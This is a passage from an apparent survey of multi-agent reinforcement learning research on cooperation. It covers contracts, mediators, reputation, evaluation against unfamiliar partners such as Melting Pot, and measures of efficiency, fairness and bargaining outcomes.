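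In the prisoner's dilemma, contracting reached the highest possible total reward at all three group sizes, while selfish agents ended up defecting. In Cleanup with four or eight agents, ordinary training on the game with contracts did much worse. The researchers suspected that proposers were judging contracts before anyone had learned how to respond to them, so they had agents practise under random contracts before learning which ones to propose and accept. Contracting then matched or beat the central controller in every gridworld test except Harvest with two agents, where selfish training did best because the map was large enough for the agents to keep out of each other's way.

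The results in the larger gridworlds therefore reflect both the contracts and a new training procedure, which also relaxed the consent requirement. While agents were learning which contracts to accept, only two of the non-proposing agents' votes counted at a time, so in a group of eight a contract could take effect even if others would have rejected it.

A contract could instead commit an agent to a particular action. Christoffersen and colleagues object that nobody would sign a contract to clean the river without being paid, and that a designer would have to spell out what cleaning involves. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) also limits its agreements to reward transfers, because actions can be harder to specify and enforce.

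### Gifts and automatic payments

Gifting lets an agent hand some of its own reward to another agent as an extra action at each step, with no prior agreement and nothing to enforce. In Christoffersen and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, players can make gifts only after both have moved, so a gift lowers the giver's reward and cannot change either move. A selfish player should therefore give nothing, and a co-player that expects this has no new reason to cooperate. The agents with gifting did end up at the poor equilibrium of the original game. In most games, the researchers allowed gifts as large as the contract payments, so the size of the payments cannot explain why contracts worked better there. Gifting is therefore the closest thing in the study to a contract without enforcement, although it also lacks the proposal and the vote.

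Other methods make payments automatically. In MATE, which Altmann and colleagues used as a comparison, cooperating agents exchange tokens worth a fixed amount x. With the payoffs above, mutual cooperation becomes worth 3 + 2x to each player, while exploiting a cooperator is worth 5 − x and being exploited is worth x. If x exceeds 1, cooperating is better whether the other player cooperates or defects. Multiplying all the game's rewards by ten raises this threshold to 10. The tokens also add reward to the game, since two cooperators receive 6 + 4x between them instead of 6. A fair comparison therefore has to use the original payoffs.

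Altmann and colleagues' own method, DRIVE, bases the size of the payment on the agents' rewards. An agent that has done at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with the difference between its recent average reward and the reported reward, and the two agents' rewards shift by this amount. When one player repeatedly exploits the other, the exchange swaps their payoffs of 5 and 0, as a contract with a fine of 5 would, but without requiring either player's agreement.

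In 20 training runs per setting, DRIVE kept cooperation nearly unchanged in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the Coin Game and a 12-agent Harvest when rewards grew, shrank or jumped during training. Cooperation under MATE fell in almost every such test. DRIVE depends on agents following the procedure honestly. A false reply can penalise a cooperator, and if all agents ignore the procedure, training reverts to ordinary learning. DRIVE gives agents no new action and no way to decline, so it resembles the changed rewards of the previous section as much as it resembles an institution.

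### Delegating to a mediator

A mediator can produce cooperation without transferring any reward between agents. Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, added an action called "commit", which lets the mediator act on an agent's behalf. Suppose the mediator cooperates if both players commit and defects if only one does. Against a player who has committed, committing earns 3, defecting 1 and cooperating independently 0. Committing and defecting both earn 1 against an independent defector and 5 against an independent cooperator. Committing therefore never earns less than either alternative. The environment enforces only the delegation, by preventing a committed agent from acting for itself until a set number of steps has passed.

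In longer games nobody knows the mediator's best strategy in advance, so Ivanov and colleagues trained the mediator alongside the agents to maximise the total reward of those who committed. In versions of the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, this objective alone could lead agents to refuse to commit, either because they did badly under the mediator's plan or because they could gain by exploiting those who had committed. Constraints that made committing worthwhile for the individual solved this problem, and longer commitments gave the mediator more influence. The mediator also pooled the observations of everyone who committed, so some of its advantage in other games might come from better information.

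A mediator can be sound in theory and still fail because agents never learn to use it. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) compares two mediator designs in a two-agent version of Cleanup, where agents decide at the first step whether to delegate for the whole episode. If both agents delegate, the mediator in either design plays a cooperative policy trained beforehand. If only one does, the first design lets both agents play as they otherwise would, while the second punishes the agent that did not delegate. In the paper's experiments, agents learned to delegate every time under the first design and never under the second. During training, an agent that delegated to the punishing mediator usually met one that had not, and both did badly.

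### Reputation passed through a network

Reputation gives agents new information without enforcing anything, so a bad reputation has consequences only if other agents learn to act on it. In *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed ten agents on a social network and paired them at random to play. Each agent kept a score between −1 and 1 for every other agent and shared its scores with its neighbours. In their donation game, a donor could give up 0.3 to give its partner 0.5. Donating therefore benefits the donor only if it brings the donor, on average, more than 0.6 extra donations later.

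Song and colleagues' method, COOPER, learns how to combine neighbours' opinions, how to revise a score after a direct encounter and how to act on the result. In an easier donation game with a cost of 0.1, groups of COOPER agents cooperated, while PPO agents with no reputation system came to defect. In the Coin Game the improvement was only moderate. Removing gossip in the donation game reduced cooperation considerably, and removing the updates from direct encounters prevented it from emerging. All results are averages over six runs.

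They also put a single COOPER agent among programmed agents that cooperated only with partners whose score was above 0.5. The COOPER agent learned to keep cooperating, which raised its score above 0.5, so the programmed agents began cooperating with it. When it was at the hub of the network, its positive assessments of agents that had cooperated with it spread to the other agents, which then began cooperating with one another.

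The comparison with PPO does not isolate the effect of reputation, because COOPER also has extra network modules and a training term that pulls an agent's scores towards its neighbours' average. Training PPO agents that receive the same scores as an extra input would help separate the effect of reputation from that of the learning method. In fully connected networks, the agents tended to defect against partners they had previously cooperated with and to cooperate with those they had defected against, which does not look like rewarding a good reputation.

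### Comparing institutions with the same agents

Researchers usually have to build a reinforcement learning agent for one institution, so it is hard to test the same agent under several. Tewolde and colleagues avoided this problem by using large language models, which can read the rules of each game. They did not train the models, but told six of them, five from 2025 and the older GPT-4o, to maximise their own points, and had them play with every combination of partners.

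The benchmark contains four dilemmas. One is the prisoner's dilemma, and another is a three-player public goods game in which contributions grow by half and are then shared equally. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5, and undercutting the other is profitable. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with a second player, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns.

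The models played each game once as a control, and then under these institutions:

- *Repetition.* The same players meet again with a probability of 0.8 after each round and see their last three rounds.
- *Reputation.* Players change partners every round and see their new partner's record. A fuller version also includes the records of the partner's earlier partners.
- *Mediation and contracts.* Each model proposes a mediator or a contract, the players vote, and the winning proposal applies to those who delegate or, in the case of a contract, if everyone accepts.

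In the table below, 0 is the average payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The figures for single games are calculated from the average payoffs that Tewolde and colleagues report. The last column gives the result of their evolutionary test, which starts with equal shares of the six models and repeatedly increases the share of the models that earn more.

| Institution | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average | After evolution |
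|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | not tested |
| Fuller reputation | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | not tested |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without an institution such as repetition or contracts, the newer models defected almost all the time, while GPT-4o still cooperated in about half of its decisions outside the public goods game. Contracts worked best on average, but repetition worked better in the trust game. Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, fuller reputation information, mediation and contracts can each sustain cooperation in equilibrium, so the large differences in cooperation between them come from how the models used them. GPT-4o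 and the small Qwen model often failed to delegate to the winning mediator, which explains much of the gap between mediation and contracts. Under reputation, models cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record.

Repetition, mediation and contracts all passed the evolutionary test, and repetition did so without any enforcement. But the test only changes the proportions of six fixed models, so weak models become rare and no model learns a new way to exploit the institution. The test could not be run on reputation because partners changed every round, which left no fixed table of payoffs between models.

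### Does enforcement assume the answer?

Enforcing a contract can remove the problem under study. With a fine of 2.5, the agents no longer face a prisoner's dilemma, and even naive learners should cooperate. Christoffersen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents cannot break a contract. Ivanov and colleagues make a related criticism of methods that blend agents' rewards, arguing that these make the setting more cooperative rather than the agents. A contract's design can also supply information that agents would otherwise have to learn. In Harvest, the researchers had already identified eating from sparse patches as harmful, and the fine gave agents immediate feedback about damage that would otherwise show up much later.

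The reply is that these experiments measure which institutions are sufficient for selfish agents. This is useful to know because the agents still have to propose, accept and use an institution, and the punishing mediator shows that they can fail to do so. The reply is convincing only where somebody could provide the enforcement, so it would be better to vary enforcement than to assume it. If the environment collects the fine f with probability q, the expected fine is qf, which has to exceed 2 in the example above. A fine of 2.5 then works only if q is above 0.8, and a fine of 5 only if q is above 0.4. Training agents at several values of q would show whether learners need more reliable enforcement than they should in theory.

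Even when an institution clearly raises cooperation, the cause may not be the one the researcher had in mind. These controls separate the main possibilities:

| Institution | Control | What a similar level of cooperation would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | deliver messages taken from other episodes | the content of the messages does not matter |
| Contracts | keep the proposal and vote but transfer nothing | agreeing is enough, without the payments |
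| Contracts | impose the contract without a vote | consent does not matter |
| Mediator | share the agents' observations but let them act for themselves | better information explains the effect |
| Reputation | shuffle the scores among the agents | agents are not relying on who did what |

Neither Christoffersen and colleagues nor Tewolde and colleagues include a contract that transfers nothing in their comparisons. This control matters most for language models, which may keep an agreement simply because they made one. With learning agents, researchers should train a new group under each control. Scrambling messages only after training shows whether the agents have come to depend on them, but it does not show whether agents that never had a working channel would have learned to cooperate in some other way.

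## Which partners the trained agents are tested with

The same trained agents can look cooperative or hostile depending on who their partners are in the test. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, the 2026 preprint that introduced DUOS, Lee and colleagues compared five learning rules in the Coin Game, where players can take each other's coins. They had each rule play the other four and, separately, a copy of itself. The two rankings are close to opposites:

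| Learning rule | Rank against the other rules | Rank against a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|
| SHAPER | 1 | 5 |
| M-FOS | 2 | 4 |
| DUOS | 3 | 1 |
| Naive learner | 4 | 3 |
| Reciprocator | 5 | 2 |

SHAPER averaged 0.53 points per step against the naive learner, which lost 0.75, so SHAPER had evidently learned to take its opponent's coins. Two copies of SHAPER probably take each other's coins, which would explain why it scored far below the other rules in self-play, where the top three were close together. A study that used only self-play would therefore have ranked SHAPER last of the five rules, although it came first in the tournament.

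### What each kind of partner can show

Researchers use five kinds of test partner, which support different claims:

| Test partner | What a good result shows | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| *Self-play*: copies, or agents that trained together | the learning rule can produce cooperation | the agents may rely on a convention that only they share |
| *Cross-play within a method*: agents from separate runs of one method | separate runs lead to compatible behaviour | partners with other learning rules or goals may behave differently |
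| *Cross-play between methods*: agents with different learning rules or welfare functions | cooperation survives these differences | the result depends on which methods take part |
| *Held-out co-players*: partners the agent never met in training | the agent copes with unfamiliar behaviour | the test partners may resemble the training partners |
| *Trained exploiters*: opponents that learn to profit from this agent | the exploiter found little to gain | a better exploiter might find more |

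Self-play is the easiest test to run because training already produces the pairs, but the result depends heavily on whether the agents trained with others of the same type. M-FOS ranked near the bottom in self-play in the prisoner's dilemma after training only against naive learners, while a variant that trained mostly with another M-FOS learner cooperated almost all the time. DUOS spent 40% of its initial training with copies of itself, and in those games each copy received the average of both rewards. Its first place in self-play is therefore partly due to the shared reward as well as the learning rule.

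### Cooperation between separately trained agents

Self-play is the wrong test if different organisations will train the agents. Stastny and colleagues give the example of two companies that separately train systems to negotiate for them and never discuss which norms the systems should follow. To see what might happen, they tested two learning methods in two social dilemmas (the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game) and two bargaining problems (the asymmetric bargaining Coin Game and the repeated asymmetric concert game). In the concert game, the two players get payoffs of 4 and 1 if they agree on Bach, and 2 each if they agree on Stravinsky.

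The two methods were LOLA, the opponent-shaping rule, and amTFT, the version of tit-for-tat built from trained policies. Lerer and Peysakhovich had trained amTFT's cooperative policy on the sum of the rewards, but Stastny and colleagues let the designer choose any welfare function. They trained some agents on the sum and others on the sum minus a penalty for unequal rewards. They also made the punishment harsher by having the agent minimise its partner's reward instead of maximising its own. LOLA has no welfare function to set, so in the bargaining games they grouped the LOLA agents by the outcome each pair had reached together.

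After training, the researchers compared pairs of agents that had trained together with pairs whose members came from separate runs. They scored each pair using whichever of the study's welfare functions gave its outcome the highest score. In the two dilemmas, separately trained agents generally cooperated about as well as agents that had trained together. In the two bargaining games, separately trained agents did slightly worse if they had the same welfare function and much worse if they had different ones.

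In the concert game, LOLA agents from different runs could keep going to different concerts, although each had cooperated in self-play. amTFT does not correct this, because a player gains nothing by attending alone, so doing so never counts as defection. In the bargaining Coin Game, amTFT wrongly punished moves that served a different idea of fairness. Agents with the same welfare function can also differ on details, such as when the disadvantaged player may take its own coin, which may be why these agents did slightly worse with partners they had not trained with.

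Lee and colleagues paired DUOS agents from different training seeds in the prisoner's dilemma and found that they learned to cooperate much as copies from the same seed did. But the prisoner's dilemma has only one cooperative outcome, so a good cross-play result in that game is weak evidence about bargaining.

The size of the drop in the bargaining games is less certain than its direction. Almost all LOLA agents in the bargaining Coin Game settled on roughly egalitarian outcomes. Stastny and colleagues labelled agents "utilitarian" if their outcomes were slightly closer to the highest total reward, and pairing agents across the two labels caused little extra failure. They also discarded some runs, including ones in the concert game where amTFT agents had trained on the sum of rewards but reached the egalitarian outcome. This made the comparison between welfare functions cleaner, but a company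 that trains only one system might not notice that the system had learned a different norm from the one intended.

### Adapting to another norm

As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues proposed *norm-adaptive* policies, which can follow different norms in different circumstances. Their version of amTFT picks a welfare function from a set of acceptable ones. If its partner's moves fit a different welfare function, the agent draws a new one from its set. It punishes its partner only if it detects defection. In the concert game, coordination failed only when the two agents' sets had no welfare function in common. Cooperation also improved significantly in the bargaining Coin Game, even when only one agent could adapt.

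Adapting has a price, though. Suppose each player in the concert game can either insist on its favourite concert or accept both, and that two flexible players are equally likely to settle on either. Their average payoffs are then:

| | Second player accepts both | Second player insists on Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| First player accepts both | (3, 1.5) | (2, 2) |
| First player insists on Bach | (4, 1) | (0, 0) |

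Each player does better by being flexible when its partner is stubborn and stubborn when its partner is flexible, so the choice between the two is a game of Chicken. The players no longer have to fight over the concert itself, but they now conflict over who should be flexible.

Stastny and colleagues argue that no design can remove this trade-off entirely. Suppose both agreements are equilibria, and each player uses the policy from the agreement it prefers. The first player can then earn at most 2. If it could earn more by pressing for Bach against a partner that follows the Stravinsky agreement, it would have a reason to abandon that agreement, so the agreement would not be an equilibrium. By the same argument, the second player can earn at most 1. Their payoffs are therefore at best (2, 1), and each agreement gives one player more than that and the other no less.

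A pair of policies that does better than (2, 1) must give at least one player a reason to deviate. A designer therefore has to accept either some lost deals or some risk of exploitation. Outcomes can be worse than this limit suggests, because a policy that permanently punishes any departure from its own norm can also be part of an equilibrium. Two such policies with different norms can end up punishing each other forever.

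The experiments also assume that the agents know each other's rewards. An agent needs this information to distinguish a partner with a different idea of fairness from one that is defecting. In a negotiation with private values, a partner could present a selfish demand as a fair one, and a norm-adaptive agent might accommodate it.

### A tournament of learning rules

A tournament extends cross-play to many methods at once. In the matrix games, every pairing in Lee and colleagues' study played 128 *lifetimes* of 50 matches, with 20 rounds in each match. The agents adapted to each other from match to match and started afresh in each new lifetime. A method's score was its average reward per round against all opponents other than copies of itself.

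DUOS came first in the prisoner's dilemma, ahead of LOLA with opponent modelling, even though it earned less than its opponent in six of its eight pairings. For example, it earned 2.58 against LOLA's 2.76, but this result still helped its ranking because it was well above DUOS's average of 2.18. Tit-for-tat likewise won Axelrod's tournaments without outscoring any single opponent.

DUOS won two pairings, including one by a wide margin against the naive learner, but it would have come first without those two opponents. If we recalculate the scores using only DUOS and the six rules that beat it, DUOS still leads with 1.83, and LOLA is second with 1.68. In matching pennies, DUOS beat all six opponents but came second because SHAPER won by larger margins overall.

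The rankings changed even more between games. M-FOS came first in Stag Hunt and SHAPER in the Coin Game, but in Chicken they finished seventh and fifth out of seven. Defecting in Chicken means going straight instead of swerving, and two players who both go straight get 0. M-FOS and SHAPER each earned about 3.9 against the naive learner, which swerved. Against each other they earned only 0.06 and 0.26, because neither would swerve. The naive learner finished second in the tournament because it swerved and earned about 1 point against each of them.

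When paired in Stag Hunt, the two methods earned 3.97 each out of a possible 4. Both players in that game want the same outcome, so an agent that pushes for its own favourite also pushes for its partner's. Results from Stag Hunt therefore don't show how two such agents behave when their favourite outcomes conflict.

The ranking also depended on which agents entered. Lee and colleagues first ran the Chicken tournament without SHAPER, and DUOS came first with 1.81. When they added SHAPER, DUOS fell to third with 1.52 and Reciprocator rose from third to first, although neither agent's rule had changed. SHAPER went straight almost every time, so opponents that refused to yield did much worse against it than those that gave way. Lee and colleagues published both rankings, so readers can see how much one entrant affected the results.

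However, the designers of DUOS, one of the entrants, organised the tournament. They chose the games and opponents, adapted the rival methods to their own set-up and left out two rivals whose published results they could not reproduce. The paper is also a preprint, so DUOS's overall first place needs confirmation from a tournament that somebody else runs.

### Opponents trained to exploit

A tournament shows how an agent does against opponents designed for other purposes. In an exploiter test, researchers look for a weakness directly. Lerer and Peysakhovich did this by training a selfish learner against amTFT. Lee and colleagues froze DUOS's update rule and trained a small neural network to earn as much as possible against it, letting the network see DUOS's current policy before every match.

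A partner can earn a lot in these games by cooperating, so the exploiter's return alone would be misleading. Lee and colleagues subtracted from it what tit-for-tat earned against the same rule. Training against exploiters made less difference to DUOS in the prisoner's dilemma than in matching pennies, where it had helped a lot. The measure fell from 0.106 to 0.078, but the 95% interval for the change ran from −0.114 to +0.057, so the training may have had no effect in the prisoner's dilemma.

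Low exploitability is not always what a designer should want. In the Chicken tournament, DUOS used an update rule that it had learned in the prisoner's dilemma. Lee and colleagues also trained a rule on Chicken itself and entered it in the field without SHAPER:

| Measure in Chicken | Rule from the prisoner's dilemma | Rule trained on Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament score | 1.81 | 2.11 |
| Tournament rank, out of six | 1 | 3 |
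| Own reward against M-FOS | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| Exploitability | 0.02 | 0.89 |

The rule trained on Chicken had learned to swerve when its opponent would not. This earned it more, but M-FOS gained even more, and its tournament score rose from 1.60 to 2.31. Stastny and colleagues describe this trade-off, in which the stubborn rule is safer from exploitation but the flexible one is better at avoiding crashes. A company that only wants a high return from today's opponents would choose the flexible rule. But if many companies did so, their competitors would have more reason to build agents like M-FOS.

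An exploiter can prove that an agent has a weakness, but the agent may still have weaknesses that the exploiter fails to find. The exploiter's gain is therefore a lower limit on what a better-trained opponent could achieve. Researchers should report how long the exploiter trained and what it could observe, since a weak exploiter can make an agent look more robust than it is.

### Unfamiliar partners in Melting Pot

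*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduces a standard test with held-out partners. The game, including its map and rules, is called the *substrate*. The *background population* consists of bots that the researchers trained beforehand. A substrate and a background population together make a *test scenario*. The agents under test, called *focal* agents, can train in the substrate as long as their designers like, but never with the bots. During the test, the focal agents fill some of the places in the game and cannot learn further. Their score is their own average return, which excludes the bots' returns.

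The scenarios come in three forms:

- *Resident mode.* The focal agents are in the majority, so the test shows whether their cooperation survives a few strangers.
- *Visitor mode.* The bots are in the majority, and a focal agent may have to pick up their customs by watching them.
- *Universalisation.* Copies of a single focal agent fill every place, which shows what would happen if everyone behaved as it does.

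In the first two forms, the test draws each focal agent independently from the trained group. A group in which one agent always cleans and another always harvests will do badly if the draw produces only harvesters. The test is therefore stricter than ordinary self-play, where such a fixed division of labour can work well.

To make the bots, the designers decide what behaviour they want and reward it directly, using information about the game that focal agents don't have. They can also train several simple behaviours and join them with a short program. One bot in Clean Up, for example, cleans only when other players are cleaning. The designers then check each bot in 10 to 30 episodes with other bots. This procedure let them create more than 80 scenarios without writing each bot's behaviour by hand.

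Leibo and colleagues tested three learning algorithms in 21 substrates. They trained a selfish version of each algorithm and, except in the zero-sum games, a prosocial version that learned from the group's average reward. The raw scores in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* show how much the partners mattered in the open version of Commons Harvest, the game in which apples stop growing once agents strip a patch. The ranges cover the three algorithms:

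| Agents | With their training partners | First test scenario | Second test scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 16.1–16.3 | 16.1–16.2 | 15.9–16.7 |
| Prosocial | 51.2–65.7 | 16.4–24.5 | 5.5–13.4 |
| Random actions | 30.0 | 10.1 | 2.3 |

Prosocial agents earned three to four times as much as selfish ones when tested with their training partners, but they earned less in the second test scenario. Training on a collective reward had taught them to leave apples on the trees, but not how to respond when another agent ate them. Even agents that moved at random did better than selfish agents when they had the map to themselves, presumably because they harvested too slowly to deplete the apples.

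Prosocial agents scored lower than selfish ones on average across the suite. In the versions of Stag Hunt and the concert game, prosocial versions of two algorithms matched their selfish counterparts in training but scored closer to random play with the bots. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, because the agents had only learned to cooperate with cooperators and so defectors could exploit them. Clean Up was an exception, since only prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random.

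Some of the low scores instead arose because a shared reward makes it harder for an agent to tell which of its own actions helped, so prosocial agents sometimes learned poorly. In the closed version of Commons Harvest, where one agent can defend a room of apples, they earned only 17 to 28 points with their training partners, compared with 51 to 99 for selfish agents. A low score with the bots in that game is weak evidence of how well cooperation carries over to strangers, because the agents had learned less cooperation to begin with. Comparing each test score with the same agents' self-play score helps separate poor learning from poor transfer to new partners.

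Leibo and colleagues also trained selfish agents directly in each scenario to estimate the highest possible score. These agents, which they call exploiters, exploit the bots rather than the agents under test. The estimate is unreliable in games that require restraint. In the first scenario in the table, the exploiter earned 16.1 points, while two of the prosocial algorithms earned about 24 without any training with the bots.

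*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) explains that the protocol tests agents with unfamiliar individuals on a substrate they already know, so any difficulty comes from the individuals. Researchers can also use the substrates without the test scenarios. *CoDreamer* (2024) does this to study how communication helps agents that share a single reward, and it explicitly leaves out social generalisation. Its scores are therefore self-play results, even though they come from Melting Pot games.

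### Who won the Melting Pot contest

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes the results of a 2023 public contest in which teams submitted agents for four Melting Pot games. The games were an eight-player prisoner's dilemma, Clean Up, a planting game in which players prefer different colours of berry, and a game about dividing territory. Teams could practise on 22 public scenarios, and the final ranking used 51 others, with 80 episodes per submission. Eight of the 23 teams in the final scored above the best existing baseline.

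The winning team wrote a separate program for each game instead of using learning agents. The programs had rules for finding paths, avoiding attacks and telling the team's own agents from the bots, and the team improved these rules by watching where they failed. Several teams that used reinforcement learning also beat the baseline, which is evidence of progress in learning. But the top score mainly showed that people could work out good tactics for four fairly simple games.

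When an entry scored high, the bots often received low returns, especially if the entry was hand-written. In one recorded episode, two focal agents eliminated the only bot and then shared the territory. This still scored well because the score counted only focal agents. The two top teams ranked highest because of strong results in a few games, and did very badly in others.

The final scenarios were not entirely new to the teams, because during a ten-day practice phase the organisers reported scores on 12 of the 51 scenarios and let teams adjust their submissions in response. The teams could not see the bots, but they could keep changes that improved their scores. Trivedi and colleagues also suspect that the final scenarios resembled the public ones more than they had intended. A partner can therefore be new to an agent even though the agent's designers have already used scores against that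 partner to improve the agent.

Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, reanalysed the contest to find out whether the best entries were also the most cooperative. They labelled each scenario with the social abilities it seemed to require. They then used a statistical model to estimate each entry's abilities from where it succeeded, assuming that success becomes more likely as ability exceeds the scenario's demands. The top entries were more likely to do well in scenarios that required no prosocial ability, and some lower-ranked entries had stronger cooperative abilities. These estimates depend on the labels, which Tešić and colleagues want to make more complete and less redundant.

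*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes the next contest, held in 2024, in which the organisers switched to language-model agents and again tested them in unfamiliar situations. For future contests in the style of Melting Pot, Trivedi and colleagues recommend more varied scenarios, rankings that account for each game separately and several measures of social welfare. Counting the bots' returns towards the score would penalise a team that eliminates bots to take their territory, and would reward an agent for letting a defecting bot exploit it. The bots' returns are therefore best reported alongside the focal agents' own.

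## Measures of efficiency, fairness and cooperation

When one agent learns alone, its return is enough to judge its performance. In a group with conflicting interests, the same total return can come from equal sharing or from one agent taking everything. Perolat and colleagues therefore argued in 2017 that no single number can track what happens in such a group, and they described their commons game with four measures that researchers still use.

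### The four social measures

Take an episode of T steps with N agents, and let Rᵢ be agent i's total undiscounted reward. Researchers average these measures over many episodes:

- *Efficiency* is the group's reward per step, U = ΣRᵢ / T.
- *Equality* is E = 1 − ΣᵢΣⱼ|Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N·ΣRᵢ). The part after the minus sign is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality.
- *Sustainability* is S = Σtᵢ / N, where tᵢ is the average time step at which agent i collects its rewards.
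- *Peace* is the average number of agents in play, P = (NT − steps that agents spend removed from the game) / T.

Suppose one group of four agents has returns of 10, 10, 10 and 10, and another has returns of 40, 0, 0 and 0. The groups are equally efficient. The first has an equality of 1 because all the differences are zero. In the second, three pairs of agents differ by 40 and the double sum counts each pair twice, giving 240. Dividing by 2 × 4 × 40 = 320 gives a Gini coefficient of 0.75, so equality is 0.25.

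If no agent has a negative return, the lowest equality that N agents can reach is 1/N, which is 0.5 for two agents, 0.25 for four and 0.1 for ten. Equality scores from groups of different sizes are therefore not directly comparable. The score also depends on whether the researcher averages each agent's returns across episodes before calculating equality. If two agents take turns collecting everything in alternate episodes, equality is 0.5 in each episode but 1 when calculated from their average returns.

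Negative returns cause worse problems. Two agents with returns of 40 and −20 have an equality of −0.5, while two with −10 and −30 have 1.25, which is higher than the value of 1 for perfect equality. Negative returns occur in Gallego's version of Clean Up, where an agent loses one point for cleaning and 50 when another agent's beam hits it. Equality averaged −0.59 in one condition. In another run, all the agents cleaned and none ate, so they had an equality of 1.00 and an efficiency of −2.87.

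If the group earns nothing, the formula divides by zero. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) avoids this by adding a small constant to the average in the denominator. A group with nothing then counts as perfectly equal, which is reasonable only if the reader also sees how much the group earned.

Efficiency has the opposite weakness, since it ignores who gets the reward. Gallego had an AI coding agent improve a system in which a language model writes one program for all ten players of Clean Up. In some runs the coding agent kept the changes that raised efficiency, and in others it kept those that raised the return of the worst-off player. The results below are averages over two runs each:

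| Model writing the program | Objective | Efficiency | Equality | Worst-off return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | efficiency | 3.20 | 0.55 | −211 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | worst-off return | 3.16 | 0.98 | 290 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | efficiency | 3.12 | 0.66 | −196 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | worst-off return | 2.57 | 0.91 | 179 |

An efficiency of 3.20 over 1,000 steps means that the ten players averaged 320 points, yet one of them lost 211. The efficient programs made some players clean all the time, while most of the programs written for the other objective rotated the job. Rotation reduced the group's efficiency by about 1% with Gemini and by 18% with Sonnet, which had more trouble writing the coordination code. The loss of efficiency from fairness in this experiment therefore depended on which model wrote the programs as well as on the game.

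Sustainability measures the average time step at which agents collect rewards, which is only indirectly related to the state of the resource. A group that harvests evenly over 1,000 steps scores about 500, and one that harvests evenly but strips the map by step 500 scores about 250. But a group whose members each pick a single apple at step 900 scores 900. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), a study of language-model agents sharing a resource, measures depletion more directly. It records how long the resource stays above a critical level and the share of the agents' actions that take more than is sustainable. It also divides the group's harvest by the largest sustainable harvest, which is possible only when researchers can calculate that maximum.

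Peace is the average number of agents in play at each step. If each of 12 agents is hit by the beam ten times in a 1,000-step episode and removed for 25 steps each time, the group loses 3,000 of its 12,000 agent-steps and peace is 9. Shots that miss do not affect the measure. A score of 12 can mean that the agents have no use for the beam, or that one agent guards a territory so effectively that no others go near it. Low peace can also accompany a good harvest. In Perolat and colleagues' experiments, the apples kept growing because the agents shot each other.

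### Measures of a negotiated deal

Bargaining studies use another set of measures. The *agreement rate* is the share of negotiations that end in a deal, and *rounds to agreement* is the number of rounds needed to reach one. The *joint surplus* is the sum of the players' gains over the disagreement point, and the *Nash product* is the product of those gains. A player's *share* is its own gain divided by the joint surplus.

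The *distance to the Pareto frontier* measures how far a deal is from being Pareto-optimal. In *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning*, Li and colleagues calculated it in Colored Trails as the straight-line distance from the outcome to the nearest point on the frontier. They included mixtures of deals, such as a coin toss between two splits.

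These measures can disagree, as in the Deal or No Deal example where players A and B divide one book, two hats and three balls.

| A receives | Value to A and B | Joint surplus | Nash product | Distance to frontier | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book and three balls | (10, 6) | 16 | 60 | 0 | 63% |
| Book and two balls | (8, 7) | 15 | 56 | 0 | 53% |
| Three balls | (6, 7) | 13 | 42 | 0.89 | 46% |
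| Nothing | (0, 10) | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

All four deals are agreements, so a pair that always reached any one of them would have a 100% agreement rate. The last deal is on the frontier even though it leaves A with nothing, because A cannot gain without B losing. Judged only by distance to the frontier, it is better than the third deal, in which both players do reasonably well. The distance also depends on the units of the rewards. Doubling B's values raises the third deal's distance from 0.89 to 1.41, although the players receive the same items.

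A high agreement rate can accompany one-sided deals because the easiest way to reach agreement is to give in. A responder that accepts every offer never causes a negotiation to fail, and a proposer that learns this has no reason to offer much. Of the 547 games between people and five trained agents in Li and colleagues' study, all but 21 (96.2%) ended in a deal. People averaged 7.39 points against one agent and 5.14 against another. Players score zero when a negotiation fails, but there were too few failures to explain the whole gap.

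An agent that demands more can earn more even if it reaches fewer deals. Suppose two agents are dividing 10 points and get nothing if they fail to agree. An agent that demands 9 points and is accepted 60% of the time earns 5.4 on average, compared with 5 for an agent that always proposes an equal split and always gets it. The tougher agent's partners average only 0.6, and the average joint surplus falls from 10 to 6. Averaging the tougher agent's payoff over successful deals alone would give 9, because it would exclude the 40% of negotiations that fail.

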